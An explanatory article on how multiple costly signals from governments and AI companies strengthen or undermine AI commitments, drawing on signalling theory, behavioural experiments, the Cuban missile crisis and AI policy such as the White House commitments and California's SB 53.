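# Multivalent signalling about AI: how several signals at once strengthen or undermine a commitment, and why audiences misread them

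## What is a signal, and why does its cost make it believable?

Multivalent signalling means sending more than one signal about the same matter. One sender may do this alone, or several may do it together if observers treat them as a group. In artificial intelligence (AI), the senders are mostly governments and the companies that build AI systems. Governments signal through speeches, laws, export rules and budgets, and companies through pledges, test results, model releases and interviews. Rivals, regulators and allies watch these signals to learn what the systems can do and what the senders intend to do with them, and they usually see several at once.

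How several acts combine depends on how much a single act can prove. Economists and international relations scholars have studied that question since the 1970s. They start with a sender who knows something the audience does not and who may have a reason to lie about it.

### Signals, audiences and commitments

A signal is a statement or action from which an observer draws a conclusion about the sender's abilities or intentions, whether or not the sender intends it. In *Job Market Signaling*, an early and influential model of the subject, Spence (1973) observed that people who invest in education to earn a better wage need not think of themselves as signalling, even though employers draw conclusions from their diplomas. Spence used "signal" only for things a sender can change, such as education, and called fixed traits such as age "indices". The difference matters because a sender can fake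 only what it can change. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this approach to AI companies and defines a signal's meaning by the information it shares and the behaviour it encourages.

The audience is anyone who observes a signal and acts on it, including people the sender never had in mind. When DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a measure of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026) cite the case to show that a rival may not distinguish between a company and its state. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, is about how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI.

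A signal can be about what an actor is able to do or about what it intends to do. According to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union would go, not whether it had nuclear-capable missiles on the island. Patell and Guest divide a rival's doubts about American AI similarly. The rival may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, or that the United States is on course to get one. It may also doubt that the United States would use such an advantage to destroy it, which is a doubt about intent. A working system removes much of the doubt about what a developer can build, but nothing comparable shows what the developer will do with it in five years.

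A commitment is a sender's pledge to do or not do something later. Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the sender will uphold.

### When talk is cheap

Many pledges are cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Cheap talk can still be useful. In Farrell's example, a market has room for only one firm, and potential entrants can use talk to avoid all entering at once, though talk alone never coordinates them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

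Whether an audience can believe a sender's words depends on whether the two want some of the same things. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that words carry no information if the sender wants the same response from the audience whatever the truth is. A company that wants regulators to leave it alone will call its model safe whether or not that is true. Two laboratories that both fear an accident have more reason to believe each other, at least about accidents.

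### A worked example

Cost is the standard remedy, as Spence's example shows. An employer cannot tell able applicants, who are worth 2 to the firm, from less able ones, who are worth 1, before hiring them. Both kinds can buy education, but y units cost a less able applicant y and an able one only y/2. In this model, education teaches nothing useful for the job. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else.

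| | Wage with education | Cost of education | Net | Net without education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicant | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Less able applicant | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Signalling through education benefits able applicants, whose claim to ability is sincere, but would leave less able applicants, who would be pretending, worse off. So only the able get the education, and experience confirms the employer's rule.

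Education works as a signal here because it costs the less able more than the able. If it cost both groups the same, either both would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Spence calls this difference in cost the "critical assumption". The employer's threshold must also be between 1 and 2. At 0.5 the less able would get the education too, for a net 1.5, and at 2.5 the able would give up on it. Any threshold within the range separates the two groups, so the amount of education that counts as proof depends partly on what the audience already expects. Two employers with different thresholds could each find their own confirmed.

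Signalling can also leave honest senders worse off. If half the applicants are able and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once signalling starts, the able applicants keep only 1.25.

A costly signal is one that would cost an insincere sender too much to send or to go back on. It may cost a sincere sender nothing, as when a pledge carries a heavy penalty only if it is broken. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that, for states, the cost has to fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender.

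### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought the idea into the study of crises between states and described two ways leaders can signal. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for dropping, or sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money immediately. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

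Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in two respects. The sender bears sunk costs early and whatever happens next, but bears tied-hands costs late and only if it reneges. Timing and conditionality can combine in four ways, and the literature had named only two.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table gives one of their examples for each cell of Quek's scheme.

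| | The sender bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** (at the time of signalling) | **Sunk costs:** testbeds and other facilities for testing AI | **Reducible costs:** investment in more interpretable AI models |
| **After** (in the future) | **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems | **Tied hands:** public pledges, such as a promise to test and evaluate models |

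Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due later. In Quek's example, building an American nuclear base in an allied country sinks a cost, and running it each year adds installments. Some installments are inescapable, because leaving would cost more than staying. The sender can stop paying others, and a signal that relies on those may need a tied-hands pledge to be believed. Verification of AI systems looks like the second kind, because a government that opens its data centres to inspectors this year can shut them out the next.

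Reducible costs are paid up front, and the sender recovers some or all of them by keeping its word. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but make war less costly for a state that means to fight. Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo in October 1962 worked the same way. An example in AI is building an interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow. The developer presumably recovers the extra expense through fewer failures and easier approval if it deploys its systems with care. A developer planning to cut corners would recover less.

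CSET's sorting is loose in places. For example, it files licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs, though a licensing scheme keeps costing money for as long as it runs, and companies may pay much of the bill for a signal that the government sends. Its definition of costly signals is looser still, describing them as statements or actions for which senders pay a price "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. That fits tied hands exactly and stretches to reducible costs, since a sender who reneges forfeits the refund, but it does not fit sunk or installment costs. A government that builds a testing centre has spent the money whether or not it later keeps its promises. If the spending persuades, it is because an insincere government would not have thought it worthwhile.

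### What Quek's experiments found

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the amount and could not recover it. In the reducible version, X had paid it and would get it all back if it carried out the threat. Respondents rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

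| Average credibility | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a small cost did not raise credibility. Scores at a cost of 2 were slightly lower than at 0, though not by enough to rule out chance. Following a conjecture of Fearon's, Quek suggests that a small cost makes the sender look half-hearted, because the audience sees that X could have paid more and chose not to. Reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, perhaps because respondents found it natural that X would want its money back.

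In the version published in 2021, Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high. The results for installment costs only partly support this, because the high-cost score was significantly higher than the low-cost score (p = 0.040) but not significantly different from the costless one (p = 0.147).

All four groups in the costless column read about a threat that cost X nothing. Only the wording differed, yet their averages run from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the whole effect of high tied-hands or installment costs. The steep rise for reducible costs is therefore partly due to a low starting point, and at a cost of 10 their average is level with that for tied hands. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of respondents who read about a costless threat found it credible, close to the 51% and 56% deterred by such threats in Quek's earlier signalling games.

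Quek deliberately kept the scenario simple so that reputations and loyalties would not blur the effect of cost, but this also makes it less like real cases. Respondents judged two countries without names or histories. They were told the cost as a number, whereas a foreign ministry has to guess what a testing centre or a broken pledge costs the other side. They were also members of the public, although Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

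### Why promises of restraint are harder

The experiments also concerned a threat, while most AI commitments are reassurances, such as promises to test models, keep humans in control or refrain from some use. Yoder argues that reassuring is systematically harder than threatening. A state making a threat can often find a signal that would hurt it only if it were bluffing. A state offering reassurance usually has to expose itself to some danger, so even honest states hold back, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass as honest. Reassurance is harder still for a state whose power is growing, because its good behaviour under constraint is weak evidence of how it will behave once the constraint has gone.

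Patell and Guest consider an extreme case of this problem, in which a state is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and its rival will attack first unless reassured. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose war costs each side 5, and dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state will accept a sunk cost of up to 5 to prevent the attack. An aggressive state will accept up to 15, because it would avoid the war and then gain dominance. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

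Tied hands can work, but through a different mechanism. If breaking the pledge costs more than 10, even the aggressive state keeps it. Both types make the pledge, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces, but it does not need to. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing signals, which reveal what the sender wants, from commitments, which change the sender's incentives.

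A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power needs little foreign goodwill. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as computer chips that a state houses abroad and forfeits if it breaks its word, though they concede that governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements. Leaders and their aims also change. In the same model, a rival for which conquest would be ten times as bad as a preventive war will hold back from attacking only while it puts the chance of such a change at one in ten or less.

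All of this assumes that the rival is certain the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be much less sure. If so, modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

### Where "multivalent signaling" comes from

*Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, defines multivalent signalling as "the practice of sending more than one signal". It argues that costly signals can help prevent misperception and accidental escalation over AI, but that signalling is messier than it was in the Cold War because private companies lead much of the innovation and their interests may differ from those of their home governments. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may also assess the costs differently. Some signals turn out costlier than the sender intended. For example, when the United States promotes AI that respects democratic values, it risks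 alienating partners who do not share those values and being accused of hypocrisy.

The report's three case studies cover signalling by major powers about military AI and autonomous weapons, by the American government about "democratic AI", and by companies around the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In all three, audiences had to interpret several signals from several senders, whereas Quek's respondents saw one signal and were told its cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner conclude that such signals can complement or contradict one another. They write that matching messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment more credible, but that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to judge capabilities across different areas of technology.

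## What happens when several signals arrive together?

Multivalent signalling can come from one sender or several. A company that promises to test its models and then publishes test results sends both signals itself. A president who promises restraint and an AI company that advertises a military product the same week can also send a combined signal, if foreign observers treat both as speaking for one country. Nobody has to plan the combination, since observers will interpret the signals together anyway.

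The word "multivalent" is a little misleading because it suggests one signal with several meanings. A minister who promises "responsible" AI sends one ambiguous signal. Listeners may disagree about what it means, but they have no second act to check it against. A government that builds a testing centre and pays to run it each year sends one signal with two kinds of cost, sunk and installment. When voters and a foreign ministry hear the same speech, one signal reaches two audiences. Any of these can become part of a multivalent case if another signal follows. For example, if the government later closes its testing centre, observers have to weigh the closure against the earlier signal.

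Signals are aligned when they point to the same conclusion about the sender, and crossed when they point to opposite conclusions. *Words, Deeds and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2005) used these terms in an experiment described below. The same two signals can be aligned on one question and crossed on another. If a company rushes out a powerful model with a thorough safety report, the model and the report both show that the company is technically capable, but the rushed release and the thorough report may seem to conflict about how cautious it is.

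### The arithmetic of two signals

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is sincere, meaning that it will keep its pledge to test military AI systems before using them. Out of 1,000 governments in this position, 300 would be sincere and 700 would not.

The government then funds a testing centre. Suppose 80% of sincere governments and 40% of insincere ones would do this. That leaves 240 sincere and 280 insincere governments with a testing centre, so the observer should now put the chance of sincerity at 240 out of 520, or 46%.

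Dividing 80% by 40% gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sincere sender is to send the signal than an insincere one. Here it is 2, and it would also be 2 if the figures were 20% and 10%. A quick way to update the chance that the sender is sincere is to multiply the odds by this ratio. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 2 gives 6 to 7, or about 46%.

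Next the government invites foreign inspectors, which 60% of sincere governments would do and 20% of insincere ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If this signal is independent of the testing centre, the odds that the government is sincere rise to 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%.

| Second signal | Likelihood ratio | Odds after both signals | Belief that the pledge will hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same direction | 3 | 18 to 7 | 72% |
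| Partly dependent on the first | 1.5 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Only repeats the first | 1 | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| Independent, opposite direction | 1/3 | 2 to 7 | 22% |

In the last row, the crossed signal is as strong as the invitation to inspectors but points the other way. It outweighs the testing centre, so the observer's belief ends below the original 30%. A weaker crossed signal, with a ratio of 1/2, would have exactly cancelled the testing centre and left belief at 30%.

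The two signals are independent here if only sincerity links them. Sincere governments will tend to send both because they are sincere, and that does not distort the calculation. But suppose a summit puts pressure on every government with a testing centre to invite inspectors too. If 40% of the insincere governments with a centre now issue the invitation, instead of 20%, a sincere government is only one and a half times as likely as an insincere one to issue it. Belief then reaches only 56%, as the second row of the table shows.

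The same arithmetic shows why making many pledges achieves so little. If every government would make a pledge, whether sincere or not, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ten such pledges leave the observer's estimate at 30%. Requiring a sacrifice makes a signal more convincing only by making insincere governments less likely to send it. The figures in this example are invented, and a real observer has to guess them.

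### Counting the same evidence twice

Observers can also mistake a repeated report for new evidence. Someone who hears about the testing centre twice and counts the second report as a new signal will double the odds again and reach 63%. A third report takes them to 77%, though the evidence still justifies only 46%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how common correlation neglect is. Their participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more the closer they came. Four computers made independent estimates, which in one task were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other estimates in turn (10.5, 11 and 6).

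Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows the 12 can recover the other numbers (for example, 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). The best estimate for either group was therefore the average of the original four numbers, 7.75. Averaging the second group's messages gives 9.88 instead, because the 12 is included in all of them.

In this task, the median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The container held 10 items, so the people who double-counted came closer. Answers differed in the direction of double-counting in nine of the ten tasks, even though everybody had first passed a quiz on how the numbers were produced. Double-counting can push beliefs too high or too low, because it makes them swing too far towards whichever source is repeated, and sometimes that source is right. On average, though, the second group earned about €2.70 less, nearly half of what participants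 typically earned for accuracy.

Most people either solved the problem properly or took the averages at face value, with few in between. Tripling the stakes made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't improve their answers. Making the overlap easier to see did help. With only two computers and one average, the error almost disappeared, and most people also answered correctly when they worked with both kinds of message in the same session. When Enke and Zimmermann showed more messages but kept the required sums the same, the error grew. People mostly struggled to notice the overlap, since they could do the arithmetic once they saw they needed to.

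Participants in the Bonn experiment knew where each number came from, but an official who sees the same safety claim in a company's blog post, a newspaper and an ally's briefing may not know that all three come from one press release. However, governments employ analysts to trace sources, and the students in the experiment had no such help.

### Words, deeds and lies

Audiences have to decide how to act as well as what to believe. Duffy and Feltovich studied what people do when they receive two signals at once, using three games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

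- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Both players earn 70 points if they cooperate and 40 if they defect. A lone defector earns 80 and leaves the cooperator with 10. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a promise to cooperate deserves suspicion.
- **Stag Hunt.** Both players earn 70 if they cooperate. A defector earns a safe 55 regardless, and a lone cooperator gets 10. Players who plan to cooperate want their partners to believe them, and players who plan to defect gain nothing by lying.
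- **Chicken.** Both players earn 70 if they cooperate and 40 if they defect. A lone defector earns 80 and the cooperator 50. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and so would like the other to expect defection and give way.

The 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, took part in 12 sessions of 20. They played ten rounds of each game and met a new partner every round. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning a dollar, and people took home about $25 on average. From the second round on, one player in each pair, the sender, announced what they intended to do. The other player, the receiver, saw this announcement and what the sender had done in the previous round. In half the sessions the receiver also saw the sender's previous announcement, and could therefore tell whether the sender had lied in that round.

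Duffy and Feltovich had already run the same games with no signals, with announcements only, and with past actions only. The table compares how often players cooperated in the two experiments.

| | No signal | Words only | Deeds only | Words and deeds | Words, deeds and previous words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 39% |
| Stag Hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 78% | 82% |
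| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 58% | 60% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one signal clearly raised cooperation, but adding a second did not raise it further. In the other two games, the cooperation rate with both signals was between the rates for words alone and deeds alone. Revealing lies raised cooperation slightly, but never significantly above the rate for words alone.

These averages combine pairs who had aligned signals with pairs who had crossed signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, pairs with aligned signals did about as well as pairs with a single signal, or better, on cooperation and joint earnings. Pairs with crossed signals did about as well as pairs with no signal. The results for Chicken were less clear. Cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between aligned and crossed signals, although with all sessions taken together, players were more likely to choose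 opposite moves after aligned ones. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that receivers in Chicken were torn between returning a favour, which meant copying the sender's expected move, and earning the most, which meant doing the opposite.

Aligned signals were also the most truthful. The next table shows the share of signals that matched what the sender then did. The first figure in each cell comes from sessions where receivers could not detect lies, and the second from sessions where they could.

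| | Words | Deeds | Aligned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 56%, 64% | 73%, 82% | 77%, 86% |
| Stag Hunt | 89%, 90% | 89%, 94% | 96%, 97% |
| Chicken | 73%, 81% | 68%, 82% | 81%, 91% |

People told the truth more than the incentives would suggest, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a promise to cooperate should mean nothing. Some of this honesty depended on being watched. In the sessions that exposed lies, Prisoner's Dilemma senders who had kept a promise to cooperate and then made another kept the new one about 85% of the time. In the last round, when they had no later partner to impress, they kept it 70% of the time.

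Crossed signals still contained some information. Among senders in the Prisoner's Dilemma who had defected in the previous round and now promised to cooperate, those who had openly announced the defection kept their promise in 14 of 53 cases, compared with 7 of 93 for those who had lied about it. In Stag Hunt the figures were 12 of 16 and 1 of 18, although these are small numbers. A promise to change course was therefore more reliable after an honest announcement than after a lie. Senders' earlier announcements helped to predict their behaviour in all three games, but Duffy and Feltovich could not establish that receivers used them.

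The results don't prove that crossing signals does damage, because nobody assigned senders to send aligned or crossed signals. People who promise cooperation after defecting may be less cooperative in general, in which case their partners would have done badly anyway. Duffy and Feltovich partly address this by comparing the results with what the players' overall rates of cooperation would predict. Players matched their choices to each other better than chance after aligned signals but mostly did not after crossed ones, which suggests that receivers found crossed signals harder to use.

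The setting is also very different from diplomacy. The players were students, the sums were small, and everyone knew what each outcome was worth. All the signals were costless, whereas a government that adds a testing centre to a pledge has spent money. Results from other experiments on talk and observation also vary. Duffy and Feltovich cite a study by Wilson and Sell in which either kind of signal alone reduced contributions to a shared fund, and the two together restored them to the level without signals. In another study they cite, by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, senders had good reason to be honest, and adding observation to talk made little difference.

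### When a weak signal dilutes a strong one

In the arithmetic above, any signal with a likelihood ratio over 1 raises belief, however slightly. A sender who accepts this will include every favourable item it has. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found that this can backfire, because people who put a package together tend to add up the values of its parts, while people who judge it tend to average them. If a strong item rates 9 out of 10 and a mild one rates 5, the presenter counts a total of 14, but the evaluator's average is 7, which is lower than the strong item would have rated alone.

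In their first study, people would pay an average of $242 for an iPod with a cover, but only $177 when the same package also included a free song download. Eleven of 12 people in the seller's position chose to add the download. The groups were small, but the pattern held in a study of 227 students. Students playing customers offered $109 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, and $92 if the advertisement also mentioned a three-star restaurant. Of those playing the owner, 72% advertised both. A small follow-up found no such drop when the second attraction also had five stars, so the weakness of the extra item seems to matter more than the extra information.

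The study closest to public policy was about penalties for littering. Students rated a $750 fine 5.83 for severity on a scale from 1 to 7. A $750 fine plus two hours of community service scored 5.22, although it is the harsher punishment. When Weaver and colleagues asked 29 government employees which penalty they would recommend to deter littering, 25 chose the combination.

These studies measured how valuable or severe a package seemed, not whether people believed a promise. *Top 10 reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) came closer by testing persuasion. Government agencies and non-profit organisations chose reasons for the public to stop smoking, vote or exercise, and mixed mildly strong reasons with very strong ones. The target audiences found these lists less persuasive than shorter lists of only strong reasons. A government that attaches several vague promises to one firm commitment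 on AI may lose credibility in the same way, though none of these experiments tested that. Quek's results partly fit this pattern. A small sunk, tied-hands or installment cost did not make a threat more credible, but a small reducible cost did.

Marking down a package for a weak item can be reasonable. If senders with strong evidence rarely include weak evidence, its presence suggests that the sender is short of strong evidence, and its likelihood ratio is below 1. Weaver and colleagues looked for this inference in the iPod study. People who knew the product well had no need to guess its quality from the free download, yet the download lowered their offers as much as other people's, though the comparison included fewer than thirty people.

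Another explanation is that presenters in these studies compared the two packages directly, while each evaluator saw only one. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (2018) reports that preferences reverse between these two situations, and attributes the reversal to a change in people's reference point. If that is right, readers could judge the same list of AI commitments differently. A specialist who compares it with last year's shorter list would notice that it contains more, while a reader who sees only the new list would form an overall impression, which the weak items would lower. Presenters anticipated evaluators' judgments better when Weaver and colleagues prompted them to think about the whole package.

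### When a second source discourages disclosure

The discussion so far has treated signals as fixed, but senders choose what to reveal, and they may choose differently if they expect another source to speak. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyses this choice with a mathematical model. Each sender wants to push the audience's belief in a known direction and may have evidence, which it can hide but not fake. The audience cannot tell whether a silent sender is hiding evidence or has none.

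Adding a second sender makes the first reveal less if disclosing information costs money, for instance because the sender has to hire an outside auditor, and more if concealing it costs money. If both are free, the second sender doesn't change how much the first reveals.

Informed people expect new evidence to bring others round to their own view. Suppose a developer's own tests make it 80% confident that its system is safe. If it stays silent, regulators will put the chance at 50%. Publishing audited results would raise that to 80%, a gain of 30 points. If the developer considers the audit worth paying for when it gains at least 25 points, it will publish the results when there are no other signals.

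Now an independent laboratory announces that it will test the system too, with a test that is right 80% of the time. If the developer has said nothing, a pass will raise the regulators' belief from 50% to 80%, and a fail will lower it to 20%. The developer thinks a pass has a 68% chance, so it expects the regulators to end up at 61% on average without its publishing anything. Publishing would still leave them at 80% on average, but because that is now a gain of only 19 points, the developer saves its money and regulators get the laboratory's test instead of the developer's.

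The effect reverses when the developer risks punishment for hiding its results. Suppose its tests put the chance of safety at only 50%, and regulators will assume 80% if they hear nothing. Hiding the results gains 30 points, which outweighs a risk of punishment that the developer treats as a loss of 25 points. If the laboratory's test is still to come, a pass would raise the regulators' estimate to 94% and a fail would lower it to 50%. The developer considers these equally likely, so it expects an average estimate of 72%. Hiding now gains only 22 points and is no longer worth the risk.

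Both examples simplify the model by holding fixed what regulators conclude from silence. In the full model that conclusion also changes, and Kartik and colleagues show that under disclosure costs the audience can be worse off with two sources than with one. This can happen even if the two sources have opposite biases, so consulting a company's rival or critic doesn't guarantee that the audience will learn more. Under concealment costs, an extra source always helps. Kartik and colleagues cite one such cost, the $70 million fine that American road safety regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims.

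For AI, this suggests that a new testing body would do more good where developers face penalties for hiding results than where they must pay to publish them. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) applies the same theorem to voluntary testing and certification. The model assumes that audiences know each sender's bias and weigh evidence correctly, but the participants in Bonn often weighed it incorrectly even with only four numbers to combine.

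The 2019 paper also considers senders who can falsify their evidence but lose something by doing so. In that case, better outside information is good for everyone. Senders have less to gain by exaggerating because they expect the truth to come out anyway. Honest senders can then give up less to set themselves apart, and the audience can believe more of what it hears.

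## When do signals from governments and companies strengthen an AI commitment?

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union had been installing nuclear missiles. The blockade was a weak signal by itself. As Quek recounts, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1970 that it could have been a bluff. Quek argues that it still helped because Kennedy sent several signals at once, with different kinds of cost.

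The blockade combined some of these costs. Sending the ships was a sunk cost, and announcing the blockade in public exposed Kennedy to criticism if he backed down. Keeping the ships in place added installment costs, and Kennedy warned of "many months of sacrifice". In the same speech he announced air surveillance of Cuba, reinforcements for the base at Guantanamo, and the evacuation of families from the base.

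Soviet sources suggest that the blockade did not immediately persuade Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to give way. Three pieces of intelligence reached him just before he decided to write his letter of 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement:

- Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties.
- The Pentagon had put its forces on DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of military alert.
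- An American journalist had let Soviet agents know that the government was on the verge of intervening in Cuba.

Quek takes this account from the historians Fursenko and Naftali, who write that Khrushchev found the day's intelligence "too unequivocal to ignore". The reports described different acts and came through different channels, but all implied that the United States was preparing to fight soon. Getting hospitals ready costs little compared with a war, but it is mainly useful to a government that expects casualties.

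The reports were not fully independent, since a president determined to bluff could have ordered both the hospital preparations and the alert. They also arrived together, so we cannot tell whether one alone would have been enough.

### Four conditions for reinforcement

The Cuban case suggests four conditions under which an extra signal makes a commitment more credible.

- The signals come from separate sources. A signal that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing, as the arithmetic of independent signals showed.
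- They carry different kinds of cost. A sender who can afford to fake one may be unable to fake the other. Quek cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little evidence that the political cost of backing down was crucial in any of them, so public promises may often need this kind of support.
- They have the same specific content. Two governments that both endorse "responsible AI" may be promising different things.
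- At least one sender would lose by agreeing. Audiences expect a company's partners and customers to praise it, so they learn more when a competitor or regulator confirms what it says.

Most cases only partly meet these conditions. CSET favours matching public and private messages, which are most persuasive when the government and the company have each risked something and neither is just repeating the other.

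### When a third party's word is enough

A sender can have something to lose even if sending the signal took no resources. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, considers a country that promises to defend a weaker one, the protégé, against an adversary. Making this promise, even privately, takes no resources, but it encourages the protégé to take a harder line, which makes war more likely. If war comes and the country never meant to fight, it will have to watch its protégé fight alone.

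Suppose the protégé holds 70% of a disputed territory. In a war for all of it, it would have a 20% chance of winning alone and a 75% chance with help. If the protégé expects help, it demands the whole territory, and the adversary is equally likely to give in or fight. Without a promise of help, it keeps what it has. The table shows what each choice is worth to the third country, measured in percentage points of territory held by the protégé. Most of the numbers come from Trager's illustration of the model.

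| Third country's choice | If the adversary gives in | If the adversary fights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Promises help and would fight | 100 | 55 (75, minus 20 for the cost of war) | 77.5 |
| Promises help but would not fight | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Only a country that is willing to fight gains by promising help, so the adversary can believe the promise.

This stops working if bluffing becomes too safe. If the adversary had an 80% chance of giving in, an empty promise would be worth 84 on average, and every third country would make one. The same would happen if the protégé could win half its wars alone, because an empty promise would then be worth 75, or if the third country were so powerful that no adversary would dare to resist. Trager concludes that the third country must be powerful enough, but not too powerful.

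The two allies' interests must also be close enough. Trager argues that Germany could have learned a great deal from a British and French promise to defend Czechoslovakia in 1938, because the Czechs would have fought if they had expected help, and neither Britain nor France wanted them to fight alone. An invader would have learned less from a British promise to defend Belgium. Britain might have wanted Belgium to resist even without British help, since an enemy could use Belgian territory to attack Britain.

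Trager writes only about war, but similar reasoning may apply to AI. Suppose a government institute tells hospitals that a company's model is safe enough to use. If hospitals will act on this advice and the institute will take the blame for any accident, the statement is informative even though the institute spent nothing to make it. Hospitals would learn much less from the praise of a trade association that nobody relies on.

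### From a White House pledge to state law

In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, with help from outside experts, and to publish reports on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a model. Nine more companies signed later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

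The government and the companies were now publicly saying the same thing, but this added little evidence that the companies would keep their word. They had all endorsed one text, and each benefited from announcing it. The companies risked only embarrassment if they broke their promises, and several promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies had broken them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero there.

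A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It might protect its weights well without disclosing how, perhaps for security reasons. But outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that has done nothing, so silence weakens the pledge either way.

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which severe risks from a model would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, so the promise no longer depended on companies' relations with one government. It was also easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. But companies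 set their own thresholds, and the agreement had no penalty for crossing them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to publish a safety framework. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The threat of a fine turns something close to cheap talk into a tied-hands commitment. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers, so some evidence about a company's conduct can now come from people who did not make the promise.

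The fine is small. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of their revenue for a year. In Quek's experiments, a small tied-hands cost did not make a threat more credible than a costless one. Bad publicity and lost customers might cost a company much more than the fine, but the law does not guarantee either.

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it passed, even though the law could lead to fines for the company. That support is better evidence of sincerity than a signed pledge would be, but it is still not very strong, since Anthropic had already published a safety framework and had less to lose than a competitor without one.

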